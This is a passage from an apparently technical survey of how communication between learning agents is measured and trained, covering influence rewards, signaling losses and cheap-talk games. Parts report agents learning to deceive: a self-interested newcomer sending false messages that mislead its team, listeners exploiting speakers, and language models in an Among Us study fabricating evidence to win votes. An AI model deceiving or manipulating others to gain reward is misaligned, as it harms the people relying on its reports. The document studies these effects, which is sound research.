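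They used three tasks. In the first, the facts needed to follow a chain of lookups are split between two agents. In the second, one agent knows which of ten slots is wanted and the other has a table of codes, so the first must send a request and the second a reply. The third uses QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, and gives each agent one of the two facts needed. These are the percentages of correct answers:

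| Task and model | Examples | No message | Matched message | Another example's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of lookups, Tiny-A2D | 2,000 | 8.6 | 72.9 | 9.3 |
| Slot and code, Dream-7B | 1,024 | 9.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Science questions (QASC), Dream-7B | 1,000 | 72.6 | 80.8 | 46.8 |

On QASC, matched messages scored 34.0 points higher than mismatched ones. Only 8.2 points of this gap are improvement over sending no message, and the other 25.8 are harm from the wrong message. Every mismatched message came from a question with a different answer, which made it especially likely to mislead.

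The timing of messages also mattered. The matched figure for QASC comes from four rounds of exchange, and a single message just before the decision raised accuracy to 87.8 percent. On the slot-and-code task, a single late message gave an accuracy of only 10.8 percent, because the second agent needed the request before it could look up the code.

Gazzaev and colleagues then swapped individual facts in the sender's context and left the receiver's context unchanged. In the chain task, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4 percent of cases and gave the answer implied by the new fact in 72.9 percent. The second figure equals its accuracy with matched messages, as one would expect if it handled the swapped fact like any other. In the slot-and-code task, the receiver gave the answer implied by the new fact every time.

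### From small agents to language models

Some lessons from small agents apply to language models. A message has little effect on a listener that can work out what it needs alone, whether from the payoffs in a matrix game or by solving a GSM8K problem. The deterministic-speaker problem also arises in Cheng and colleagues' study. The sender's context completely determines its cache, so weighting substitutes by the sender's policy would give a score of zero even on the private list, where the right cache raises accuracy from 24 to 100 percent.

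Measurements are less exact when the message is a cache. With a small listener, researchers can try every symbol and calculate the resulting action probabilities. They can't try every possible cache, so they test a few substitutes. They also mostly count correct answers, which misses any change from one wrong answer to another.

The messages also get their meaning differently. Symbols in Treasure Hunt acquire meaning only as rewards shape both agents' policies. LatentMAS passes caches between copies of the same pretrained model, which already share an internal format, while Gazzaev and colleagues trained their channel with supervision. Neither study is evidence that agents rewarded only for success would develop similar messages.

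Swapping the facts shows that the receiver uses the message's content, but not whether the message reports a fact or steers the receiver toward an answer. The receiver would change its answer in the same way whether the vectors amounted to "the code in that slot is 71" or "answer 71". For QASC, the researchers first trained the sender's vectors so that a classifier could recover the correct answer's label from them. The sender starts with a scientific fact, but it may pass on something closer to "choose option C".

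## Training agents on the measures

Researchers can use these measures to test trained agents, and can also reward agents for scoring well on them during training. A high score is weaker evidence of communication when agents were rewarded for it, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the score, whether or not it helps the agents with their task.

### A reward for influence

Jaques and colleagues rewarded speakers for influencing listeners. The speaker's reward combines the ordinary reward from the game, $e$, with a bonus for influence, $c$:

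$$r=\alpha e+\beta c,\qquad c=\sum_{\text{listeners}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a_L\mid m,o_L)\,\big\|\,p(a_L\mid o_L)\,\big]$$

The bonus is the single-message score described earlier, summed over all listeners. Since the average of these scores is the mutual information between message and action, a speaker that maximizes the bonus maximizes one-step CIC. Jaques and colleagues reward the single-message score rather than the average because the speaker can then tell which of its messages had an effect.

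The two-place treasure game shows what this bonus encourages. Suppose the listener can't see the treasure and always goes left after A and right after B:

| Speaker | Listener finds the treasure | Average bonus, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always sends the symbol for the correct side | 100% | 1 |
| Always sends the symbol for the wrong side | 0% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1 |
| Always sends A | 50% | 0 |

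An honest speaker, a liar and a coin-tosser all get the same bonus when each symbol is weighted by how often the speaker sends it over all episodes. If the weights were instead the speaker's own probabilities at each moment, the honest speaker and the liar would both score zero, like any deterministic speaker, while the coin-tosser would still score 1 bit. The bonus by itself gives the speaker no reason to send accurate messages, so any pressure toward accuracy has to come from the game reward or the listener.

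### Messages in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the bonus in two games in which five agents collect apples worth 1 point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't harvest while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. In both games, each agent has an incentive to leave the cleaning or restraint to the others.

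At every step, each agent sent one symbol, which all the others received at the next step. The network's action head learned only from the game reward, while its message head learned from the combined reward $r$. In a comparison group, the message head learned from the game reward alone.

Agents with the influence bonus learned faster and collected more apples in total for most of training in both games. In the best setting for Cleanup, $\alpha$ was 0, so the message head received no game reward, and influence alone was enough to train useful messages. The best setting for Harvest used the game reward as well as influence, with $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\beta = 4.825$.

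Influence was above average in fewer than 10 percent of steps, which Jaques and colleagues interpret as a sign that listeners pay attention selectively, when a message is worth acting on. But the score could produce a similar pattern without selective attention, because rare messages score much higher than common ones. In the earlier example, the speaker sends B 90 percent of the time and the listener obeys every message, yet influence is above average only in the 10 percent of cases when the speaker sends A.

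Across 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more individual reward, with a correlation of .67 in Cleanup and .34 in Harvest. Helpful messages could explain this, but some settings may also make agents learn better, which could raise both their reward and their responsiveness to messages.

### Why influential messages might have to be useful

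Jaques and colleagues have an argument for why the bonus should lead to useful messages:

1. Nothing forces a listener to act on a message. If the message isn't valuable, the listener is free to ignore it.
2. The part of the listener that chooses actions learns only from the game reward.
3. A listener will therefore change its action because of a message only if the message contains information that helps it earn reward.
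4. So a speaker can gain influence only by providing useful information.

They present the conclusion as a hypothesis and don't extend it to influence through actions. An agent that blocks a corridor, for example, changes what others do without helping them.

The first two premises describe how Jaques and colleagues built the agents. The third is more doubtful. It holds once the listener has finished learning and the speaker has stopped changing, because by then the listener would have learned to ignore the channel if doing so earned more reward. But a listener that is still learning may respond to a symbol because of its initial random weights, or because the symbol used to be useful. Meanwhile, the speaker can earn the bonus with useless messages.

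Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the messages are reports. Training on reward strengthens any response that increases reward, so a listener will also learn to obey commands if obeying them usually leads to apples.

Jaques and colleagues add that their result may depend on repeated interaction. A speaker that sends unreliable messages will lose influence as listeners learn to ignore it, but this may not happen if the agents interact only once. In the best Cleanup setting, the message head also received no reward for apples, so its training gave it no incentive to mislead the other agents about them.

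### Separate losses for the speaker and the listener

Eccles and colleagues instead gave the speaker an incentive to signal and the listener an incentive to listen. They did this by adding terms to each agent's loss, the quantity that training reduces. If $x_S$ is everything the speaker has experienced so far, the signaling loss is

$$L_{\text{signal}}=-\lambda H(m)+\mathbb{E}\big[(H(m\mid x_S)-H_{\text{target}})^2\big]$$

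The first term encourages the speaker to use all its symbols about equally often. The second keeps the speaker's uncertainty about which symbol to send in a given situation close to a target, typically about half the maximum.

Maximizing mutual information directly would push that uncertainty to zero, but Eccles and colleagues found that this led to poor solutions. They suspect that speakers get stuck. To change gradually from sending A to sending B in some situation, a speaker has to pass through a stage where the two are equally likely, and the objective penalizes this uncertainty.

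The listening loss compares the listener's policy with the message-free policy $\bar\pi_L$ described earlier:

$$L_{\text{listen}}=-\sum_{a_L}\big|\pi_L(a_L\mid x_t)-\bar\pi_L(a_L\mid x'_t)\big|$$

Here $x_t$ is the listener's history and $x'_t$ is the same history without the messages. The loss falls as messages make a larger difference to the listener's action probabilities.

Eccles and colleagues don't expect either loss to produce good communication by itself. A speaker can signal facts that nobody needs, and most ways of making actions depend on messages will hurt the listener's performance. The losses are meant to get the agents using the channel, so that the game reward can then shape what the messages mean.

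### The digit-summing game

They tested this in a one-step game. The speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. The listener sees the symbol and a different digit, then chooses one of the 19 possible sums. Both receive a reward of 1 if the sum is right. Without communication, the listener can only guess the speaker's digit, which gives an average reward of 0.1.

Eccles and colleagues ran each version 50 times and counted a run as good if its final average reward was above 0.2:

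| Added to the game reward | Share of good runs | 95% interval | Average final reward in good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00–0.07 | none |
| Influence reward for the speaker | 0.00 | 0.00–0.07 | none |
| Listening loss | 0.88 | 0.76–0.94 | 0.92 |
| Signaling loss | 0.98 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.99 |
| Both losses | 1.00 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.98 |

During training, they also calculated how much reward each agent could gain by making the best use of the channel, given the other's current behavior. The listener's potential gain rose first with the signaling loss, because the symbols had begun to carry information, while the speaker's rose first with the listening loss, because its symbols had begun to affect the answer. Adding a loss to one agent thus gave the other a reason to start using the channel.

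The influence reward did not help in any run. Eccles and colleagues think the speaker never gained influence over the listener. They also point out that for a fixed listener, the speaker policy that maximizes influence "has no relation to the speaker's input".

For example, suppose a listener that sees a 3 always answers 8 after one symbol and 10 after another. A speaker that picks between these symbols at random changes the answer as much as one that picks according to its own digit. So if the speaker in this game did gain influence, it could steer the listener with symbols that carry no information about its digit.

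This result doesn't refute the argument by Jaques and colleagues that messages must be useful if they have influence, because that argument doesn't imply that influence will ever develop. But the fixed-listener case shows that any pressure for messages to be useful has to come from the listener's learning, not from the influence reward.

It is less clear why the influence reward worked in Cleanup and Harvest but not here. In those games, the message and action heads shared layers, which Lowe and colleagues showed can make even untrained messages predict the speaker's actions. Listeners may therefore have had something to learn from at the start. The speaker in the digit game only sends messages, so it has no action head to share layers with. Shared layers can't be the whole explanation, though, because the influence reward also gave no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt, where the heads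 shared them too.

### Training a speaker only to signal

In *An Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2024), Villanger and Bojesen tested how much a signaling loss can achieve without the game reward. In their game, Sequence Guess, the speaker sees a sequence of three letters from a three-letter alphabet and sends messages to help the listener guess it. They scaled the scores so that the best possible average is 1. Without communication, the best possible average is about 0.11.

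For continuous messages, they replaced the signaling loss with a penalty for messages that lie too close together. These are the average best scores over 30 runs, with no gradients passing between the agents:

| Messages | Speaker learns from game reward | Speaker learns from signaling loss | Speaker learns from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete symbols | 0.693 | 0.551 | 0.782 |
| Real numbers | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.897 |

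A speaker trained only to send different messages in different situations was clearly useful, because the listener still learned from the game reward and could work out what the messages meant. But both versions did better when the speaker also learned from the game reward. Villanger and Bojesen suggest that this reward matters most when a message can't hold everything the speaker knows, because the speaker then has to prioritize what the listener needs.

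### Communication between agents with different interests

Eccles and colleagues tested their losses only in fully cooperative games. They warn that in other games, both signaling and listening could harm an agent by making it easier to exploit.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis of this problem. At equilibrium in its model, the speaker in effect reports only which of several intervals its number is in. As noted earlier, the model may also explain the unused messages in the matrix games.

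Suppose the number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the speaker wants an action 0.1 higher than the listener does, and each agent's loss is the square of its distance from the action it prefers. The formula given earlier then allows at most two messages, which mean "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The listener responds with the midpoint of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. If the number is exactly 0.3, the speaker would like an action of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so the speaker has no preference between the messages. For any lower number it prefers 0.15, and for any higher number it prefers 0.65. A more precise code would fail because the speaker would gain by exaggerating.

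Each message in this example reports an interval and selects the response the speaker prefers. Crawford and Sobel also show, under further assumptions, that the listener's expected payoff rises as the agents' preferences become more similar. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

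Learning agents may never find an equilibrium even when one exists. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, tested what agents learn in a similar game. The speaker sees its target, a random point on a circle, and sends a symbol. The listener then picks a point without seeing its own target, which is $b$ degrees further around. Each agent's loss is the angle between the chosen point and its own target. When $b=0$, the agents have the same target. When $b=180$, their losses always add up to 180 degrees, so one agent can reduce its loss only by increasing the other's. If the messages carry no information, each agent's average loss is 90 degrees.

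Noukhovitch and colleagues used standard learning methods with no bonus for signaling or influence. They tried seven values of $b$ and searched 100 training settings for each. The agents learned to communicate when their interests overlapped enough, but when $b$ was 120 degrees they transferred negligible information. This is evidence that self-interested agents don't need a special incentive to learn to use cheap talk.

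They conclude that communication is proportional to cooperation, because the lowest total loss rose in proportion to $b$. But the two targets are $b$ degrees apart, so the total loss can't be less than $b$ however informative the messages are, and this explains part of the rise.

### Information that helps only one agent

When Noukhovitch and colleagues let the speaker send a real number instead of a symbol, the total loss fell, which looked like better communication. But when the two agents' targets were $b$ = 120 or 150 degrees apart, the listener in the best runs came close to its own target, while the speaker usually lost about $b$ degrees. The speaker would have lost only 90 degrees by sending noise, so the listener was extracting information that the speaker would have done better to hide.

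The problem is easier to see in idealized outcomes for $b=120$:

| Outcome | Listener's loss | Speaker's loss | Total | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages carry no information | 90 | 90 | 180 | 16,200 |
| Listener reaches its own target | 0 | 120 | 120 | 14,400 |
| Listener picks the point halfway between | 60 | 60 | 120 | 7,200 |
| Listener reaches the speaker's target | 120 | 0 | 120 | 14,400 |

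The last three outcomes have the same total loss. The same speaker could produce all three, so observation information is the same too. CIC is also the same, because the listener's choices differ only by a fixed rotation. None of these measures shows who benefits from the messages.

Noukhovitch and colleagues call it manipulation when one agent exploits the other, and reserve "communication" for cases in which both benefit. They recommend checking that each agent does better than it would without communication. To choose between training settings, they suggest using the sum of squared losses, which favors outcomes where the agents' losses are more even. Real-valued messages don't always lead to manipulation, and discrete symbols led to it in some runs.

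These results show that the argument for the influence reward is incomplete. Being free to ignore messages may protect a listener, but it doesn't protect a speaker whose messages reveal too much.

An agent can also do better by staying silent, so a low signaling score can mean that it has learned to withhold information. Noukhovitch and colleagues studied a negotiation game in which two agents divide a set of items. Without communication, the agent that moved first took almost everything. They then gave each agent a channel on which it could reveal or hide each part of its proposal. The first agent learned to hide everything, even though revealing its proposal would have been easy. After they changed the rules so that both agents did badly without communication, both learned to use a message channel and did better.

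### One self-interested agent in a team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied speakers that mislead their listeners. They first trained a cooperative team to share information about what each member saw. Then they replaced one member with a new agent and trained it to maximize only its own reward, keeping the others' policies fixed.

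In the coverage task, six agents explore a grid and earn reward for entering cells that nobody has visited. In split coverage, only cells in the right half count. In path planning, 16 agents earn reward for each step they spend at their own goals, and no two can occupy the same cell. The table shows average returns, the total reward an agent earns in an episode:

| Task | Agent | Newcomer can't send messages | Newcomer sends messages | After the team retrains |
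|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Newcomer | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Coverage | Team member | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Split coverage | Newcomer | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Split coverage | Team member | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Path planning | Newcomer | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| Path planning | Team member | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

The newcomer's return rose by 128, 229 and 112 percent when it could send messages, and the rest of the team did worse in every task. To find out what the messages meant to the team, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct team members' observations from their messages. When they applied it to the newcomer's messages, the reconstructions were false. In the coverage tasks, these messages also misled team members about which cells the group had already visited.

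The newcomer learned to mislead the other agents without being rewarded for lying, because it was competing with them for a limited supply of reward. When Blumenkamp and Prorok physically separated the agents so that they no longer competed, the newcomer's messages made no difference to performance.

The usual measures would not have shown that these messages were lies. Positive listening only requires the team to respond, and the team did respond and was worse off for it. Observation information doesn't measure truthfulness either, since it is the same for a consistent liar as for an honest speaker.

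The team members had originally learned from reward, but they could not learn to ignore the newcomer while their policies were fixed. Once they resumed training, they recovered most of their losses, and the newcomer did worse on average than when it couldn't send messages. This supports the argument for the influence reward, but only when listeners keep learning, since repeated interaction with fixed listeners isn't enough.

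The experiment favors the lying newcomer in one respect, because its training used information about how its messages would change the team's actions. Blumenkamp and Prorok didn't train both sides at the same time, which they left to future work, so their results don't show whether a liar that kept adapting could stay ahead of a team that was also learning.

### Rewarding influence only when it helps

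More recent work adds a test of usefulness to the influence reward. Martinez, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models*, developed a system called CORAL, in which a speaker observes the environment and sends 32 numbers at each step to a listener that acts. The speaker learns to predict what will happen next and to keep its messages consistent over time. It also earns credit for influence, measured as

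$$\mathrm{ICE}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,\pi_L(\cdot\mid o_L,\mathbf{0})\,\big\|\,\pi_L(\cdot\mid o_L,m)\,\big]$$

The substitute message is a vector of zeros. The training objective multiplies this score by a measure of usefulness. This measure combines how much the message raises the listener's estimate of its future reward with the advantage, an estimate of how much better the listener's action was than expected. Martinez and colleagues rescale both quantities, average them, and set negative results to zero, so influence at unhelpful moments is not rewarded.

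They also gave a listener random messages, and the results show why influence alone is a poor objective. The influence score stayed very high, and in several tasks it was higher than with the trained speaker, but the listener didn't consistently solve the harder tasks. With the trained speaker, influence rose early in learning and then gradually fell in tasks that the listener mastered. A falling influence score can be a sign of success, because the listener no longer needs as much help.

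To test the influence objective, Martinez and colleagues trained another speaker without it. They then fixed each speaker's policy and paired it with new listeners on new tasks, using 30 random seeds. Listeners paired with the speaker trained without the objective needed almost twice as many interactions to match the full system. Their final performance was also worse in two tasks, one with lava to avoid and one with moving obstacles. This is good evidence that the objective helped, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the usefulness weighting, because Martinez and colleagues removed the influence score and its weighting together.

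In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) rewarded speakers for moving listeners' beliefs toward the truth. They trained language models to play a version of *Among Us*, in which four crewmates complete tasks while an imposter tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, everyone discusses who the imposter is and then votes to eject someone.

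After each message, the researchers measure the probability that each living crewmate would vote for the real imposter. The speaker's reward is the change in the sum of these probabilities. If a message raises the sum from 1.2 to 2.0, the speaker earns 0.8. A message that makes crewmates suspect the wrong player earns a negative reward, although the original influence reward would give it a positive bonus. A listening objective also trains the crewmates to identify the imposter from what they have seen and heard. Imposters learn from the opposite speaking reward, so they gain by drawing suspicion away from themselves.

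In the standard version of the game, crewmates trained with both objectives won twice as often as those trained only on the game reward. Most of the improvement came from the listening objective. The speaking reward added relatively little, and the models often shared their suspicions even without it.

Sarkar and colleagues also found that when all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes learned to say nothing. The imposter was then the only player to speak, and everyone voted it out. The crewmates' constant silence carried no information about what they had seen, but it still revealed the imposter. The researchers prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed.

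The trained crewmates often accused the imposter directly and offered evidence, such as a claim that a player was leaving the room where the body lay. But they often "simply make up evidence" to win votes. The speaking reward depends on whether listeners come to suspect the right player, so a false report can be rewarded as much as a true one.

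## Signaling games in which reports and commands score the same

The easiest way to check whether any of these scores distinguishes reports from commands is to apply them to games where someone has argued, on other grounds, that a message is one or the other. Philosophers and economists have built several such games, most of them small enough to score by hand.

### Lewis's game

The simplest signaling game of this kind comes from David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. The world is in one of two equally likely states. A speaker sees the state and sends one of two messages, and a listener who sees only the message takes one of two actions. Each state has one correct action, and both players earn 1 if the listener takes it and 0 otherwise. The two-place treasure game has this form when the listener can't see the treasure, so this section uses its labels.

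Two codes work perfectly, one in which both agents pair A with left and B with right, and one in which both do the reverse. Lewis called these codes signaling systems, and Blume, Lai and Lim note that economists would call them separating equilibria. In four other equilibria, the speaker always sends the same symbol, the listener always goes to the same side, and they earn 0.5 on average.

Very simple learners can find a working code. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) describes a model in which the speaker has an urn of balls for each state and the listener has one for each message. The speaker draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the message it stands for. The listener then draws a ball from the urn for that message and takes the action it stands for. After a success, both add another ball of the kind they drew, and after a failure they change nothing.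 Neither code has an advantage at the start, so which one emerges depends on chance.

Either code is perfectly reliable, so observation information is 1 bit. The listener's action goes with the symbol in exactly the same way, so IC is 1 bit as well. CIC is also 1 bit if the substitute messages are A and B equally often. (Weighting them by the speaker's own probabilities would give zero, as for any deterministic speaker.)

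Lewis's example, retold in *Communication and Representation* (2020), is the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if the British army is coming by land and two if it is coming by sea, and Paul Revere responds accordingly. Two lanterns could mean "they are coming by sea" or "prepare for an attack by sea". Blume and Board (2009), in *Language Barriers*, explain that Lewis called these readings "signal-that" and "signal-to", and that both fit such examples equally well. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, similarly argues that a signal in such a game refers to a state and an action together.

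### Renaming the symbols

Swapping A and B throughout doesn't change mutual information, as in the first treasure example. It doesn't change CIC either, as long as the weights on the substitute messages are swapped too.

Translating message A as "go left" instead of "the treasure is on the left" doesn't change the agents' policies. Any score based on how often states, messages and actions occur together, or on how the listener responds to each message, must therefore be the same under both translations.

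This argument applies when "report" and "command" are two interpretations of the same behavior. In a richer game, a speaker that reports might send different messages from one that commands, so their scores could differ.

### Turning reports into recommendations

Economists who work on information design study what a speaker should reveal to a listener who then acts in their own interest. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in 2011 that a speaker can replace any signaling scheme with one that only recommends actions, without changing the outcome.

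We can merge all the messages after which the listener would choose a particular action into one message recommending that action. The action was the listener's best choice after each of the original messages, so it is still the best choice when the listener knows only that one of them would have been sent. Each state leads to the same actions with the same probabilities as before, so both players' expected payoffs stay the same.

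Suppose the treasure can be in four equally likely places, two on the left and two on the right, but the listener only has to choose a side. A speaker that names the exact place has 2 bits of observation information, while one that says only "go left" or "go right" has 1 bit. IC and CIC are 1 bit for both speakers, and the listener finds the treasure every time.

The drop in observation information isn't a reliable sign of a command, because a speaker that reports only the side also scores 1 bit. A speaker that gives only commands could score 2 bits if it used one word for "go left" when the treasure was near and a synonym when it was far away.

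Kamenica and Gentzkow's result requires the speaker to commit to a scheme before seeing the state, and the listener to know the scheme and respond as well as it can. The speaker also needs to know what the listener already knows, or it can't always tell which action to recommend. To meet this last condition, *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assumes that the speaker sees the whole state and that the listener's observation is common knowledge. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) similarly proves that signals that recommend actions leave the listener's expected payoff unchanged in games where the listener commits in advance to how transparent the signals will be.

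The merging step doesn't require commitment, which trained agents don't usually make. If the listener in a cheap-talk equilibrium never randomizes, then after merging messages that lead to the same action, the speaker can still induce the same actions and has no new reason to deviate. Commitment does affect which outcomes the speaker can achieve.

### Who has to deliberate

Lewis's discretion test classifies a message as indicative if only the listener has discretion, imperative if only the speaker does, and neutral otherwise. *The Information in Emotion Communication* objects that this test gives every message in a code the same label, although some codes surely contain both indicative and imperative messages.

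Huttegger built a game in which some messages can be reports and others commands. It replaces discretion with deliberation, meaning any processing of information that affects the payoffs, for example by causing a delay. California ground squirrels seem to have one alarm call for predators in the air and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes give the "air" call for a ground predator that is already close and the "ground" call for a bird that is still far away. Huttegger suggests reading the "air" call as an order to take cover and the "ground" call as a report that leaves the other squirrels to decide what to do.

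In a simple version of the game, a predator is either close or far away, and each case has its own correct escape. If the predator is close, the speaker should deliberate before calling and the listener should act at once. If it is far away, the speaker should call at once and the listener should deliberate before acting. Both agents earn 1 if the listener escapes correctly and the right agent deliberates, and 0 otherwise.

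Only two of the game's 54 equilibria in pure strategies are strict, meaning that either agent would do worse if it alone changed its strategy. They are the same code with the symbols swapped, and every one of Huttegger's simulated populations reached one or the other. By Lewis's test, the message for a close predator is imperative and the message for a distant one is indicative.

Observation information, IC and CIC are again all 1 bit, and scoring each message separately doesn't distinguish reports from commands either. Each message raises the probability of its action from 0.5 to 1, so its influence is $\log_2(1/0.5)=1$ bit.

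Huttegger then relaxed the rules so that the correct escape still earns 0.5 if the wrong agent deliberates. This adds four strict equilibria in which the same agent always deliberates:

| Who deliberates | Average reward | Observation information, IC and CIC | Lewis's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the listener | 0.75 | 1 bit each | Every message indicative |
| Always the speaker | 0.75 | 1 bit each | Every message imperative |
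| Whichever agent the situation requires | 1 | 1 bit each | One of each |

Simulated populations reached each of the two best equilibria about 40 percent of the time and each of the other four about 5 percent of the time. The agents in the first two rows can use the same code, and they earn the same average reward, but the labels are opposite.

An observer who could see which agent deliberates could tell these cases apart. But Huttegger notes that the distinction loses its meaning when payoffs don't depend on who deliberates, because the game then becomes Lewis's again. Trained agents are usually in this situation. Treasure Hunt doesn't penalize deliberation, and a standard neural network does the same amount of calculation whichever message it sends or receives.

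Some researchers also doubt that deliberation is the right criterion. Franke (2012) argues in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* that messages in Lewis's game seem to be hybrids of assertions and directives, and that models should separate the two by the criteria linguists use to classify clauses across languages. As Chen explains the objection, field linguists don't identify imperatives by checking whether anyone deliberated. Chen adds that the objection matters less for animal signals, which Huttegger also wanted to explain.

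In 2011, the philosopher Kevin Zollman raised an objection that has more to do with measurement. He argued that an indicative message should carry complete information about the state but not about the action, and an imperative message the reverse. In Huttegger's game, both kinds of message carry complete information about the state and the action.

### Two listeners with different jobs

Zollman's alternative game has one speaker and two listeners who must take different actions. For example, suppose a chest is on the left or the right, and a lever that unlocks it is always on the opposite side. One listener has to go to the chest and the other to the lever. Only the speaker can see where the chest is, and it can send each listener a different symbol. All three earn 1 if both listeners go to the correct sides, and 0 otherwise.

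(Chen's summary gives the same pair of actions as correct in both states. This is probably a misprint, because the equilibria Chen describes work only if the listeners exchange actions when the state changes, as they do here.)

Zollman distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium, one using assertions and the other directives:

| | Sent if the chest is on the left | Sent if the chest is on the right | Chest listener | Lever listener |
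|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions | A to both | B to both | A: left, B: right | A: right, B: left |
| Directives | A to chest listener, B to lever listener | B to chest listener, A to lever listener | A: left, B: right | A: left, B: right |

In the first equilibrium, A can be read as "the chest is on the left", and each listener works out where to go. In the second, A can be read as "go left". The reward is the same in both.

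If we score each listener separately, the two equilibria look identical. Each listener's symbol reveals the chest's location and determines where that listener goes, so every score is 1 bit. The difference appears when we put both listeners' messages into one table:

| | Observation information, each listener | IC, each listener | Observation information, pooled | IC, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
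| Assertions | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Directives | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

When the messages are assertions, A always means that the chest is on the left, but one listener responds to it by going left and the other by going right. When they are directives, any listener who receives A goes left, and one listener or the other receives A wherever the chest is. The causal influence of communication (CIC) is 1 bit in both cases because it compares the effects of messages on one listener at a time.

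The pooled scores separate assertions from directives only because they treat A as the same message whichever listener receives it. Swapping A and B on the lever listener's channel alone, in both the speaker's policy and that listener's policy, turns the directives into the assertions in the table. Both listeners still go to the same places in every episode.

If agents learned a separate code for each listener, the two codes would match only by chance, so about half of the successful runs would count as assertions and half as directives. The design of the agents can also rule out one of the two. If the speaker has to broadcast one symbol to everyone, as in Cleanup and Harvest, only assertions can work. If the listeners use identical networks and can't tell which job they have, they will respond to each symbol in the same way, so only directives can work. In either case, the pooled score would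 mostly reflect the researcher's design.

The result also depends on how the log describes actions. If the listeners face each other and the log records turns from each listener's point of view, going to opposite sides counts as the same action. Pooled IC would then be 1 bit for the assertions and zero for the directives.

Chen objects that neither equilibrium mixes reports and commands, and proposes a different game in which part of each message shows which of the two it is.

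### A speaker with a limited vocabulary

A message can also carry more information about the action than about the state for reasons unrelated to commands. Blume and Board define a message's indicative meaning as the set of states in which the speaker sends it, and its imperative meaning as the action it leads to. They show that the two meanings can diverge when the speaker doesn't always have every message available.

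In one of their examples, the speaker sees a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and both agents want the listener to choose a number as close to it as possible. The speaker can always send $m_0$, but it has access to $m_1$ only with probability $p$, and the listener doesn't know whether it does. At equilibrium, a speaker with both messages sends $m_1$ for numbers above

$$\theta=\frac{4p+\sqrt{9-8p}-3}{4p}$$

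When $p=0.5$, the cutoff is 0.618. The listener chooses 0.809 after $m_1$ and 0.427 after $m_0$. The second choice is a compromise between 0.309, which the listener would choose if it knew that the speaker had both messages, and 0.5, which it would choose if it knew that the speaker had only $m_0$.

These messages carry 0.70 bits about the listener's action but only 0.32 bits about the number. The message determines the action exactly but leaves the state uncertain, so by Zollman's criterion it looks more like a command. But when $m_1$ is always available, the cutoff is 0.5 and both scores are 1 bit, and making $m_1$ less reliable didn't turn the speaker's messages into commands. The difference also disappears if $o_S$ includes which messages the speaker has available, because $o_S$ then determines the message completely.

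### Meanings that people bring to a game

People may care whether a message is a report or a command even when both would convey the same information. *Directives, expressives, and motivation* (2017) models a supervisor whose directives both reveal the true state and lead to the right action, so they are as informative as any report. But a directive can also reveal a lack of trust, which might explain why people sometimes find directives offensive.

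Sémirat (2024), in *Indicative versus Imperative Meaning in Cheap-Talk Games*, tested whether people in a laboratory game give messages an indicative or an imperative meaning. In cheap-talk theory, they have no reason to, since swapping all the messages leaves the pairings of states and actions unchanged. Sémirat counted a message's meaning as indicative if it went unequivocally with one state, and as imperative if it went unequivocally with one action. Two treatments tested whether the meaning that emerged depended on a conflict between the players over which action should go with which state. In two others, Sémirat imposed the only meaning on which players could coordinate, then introduced a conflict to see which meaning lasted longer.

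The experiment took place in February 2024 with 386 participants. That June, with the analysis still under way, Sémirat reported that the two meanings seemed to be related to coordination and conflict, but did not say which meaning went with coordination and which with conflict. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about agents like those in Treasure Hunt, because human participants already speak a language that has both statements and commands.

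## What the gap between coordination and causal influence shows

A command such as "go left" should send the listener left whatever it sees. A report such as "the treasure is beside the fountain" should send the listener left or right, depending on where it sees the fountain. Instantaneous coordination (IC) pools over contexts, while causal influence of communication (CIC) holds the context fixed. So a report should score lower on IC than on CIC, and a command should score the same on both. Comparing the two scores partly tests whether a listener does more than follow instructions, which none of the measures surveyed by Peters and colleagues does alone.

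### The gap as a single quantity

An experimenter replaces the speaker's messages with substitutes drawn from one fixed distribution, the same for every context, and records how the listener responds. In these runs IC is $I(m;a_L)$ and CIC is $I(m;a_L\mid o_L)$. The difference between them is itself a mutual information:

$$I(m;a_L\mid o_L)-I(m;a_L)=I(m;o_L\mid a_L)$$

The proof uses the chain rule. The information that a message carries about a pair of variables is what it tells about one of them, plus what it tells about the other once the first is known. We can apply this to the listener's action and context in either order:

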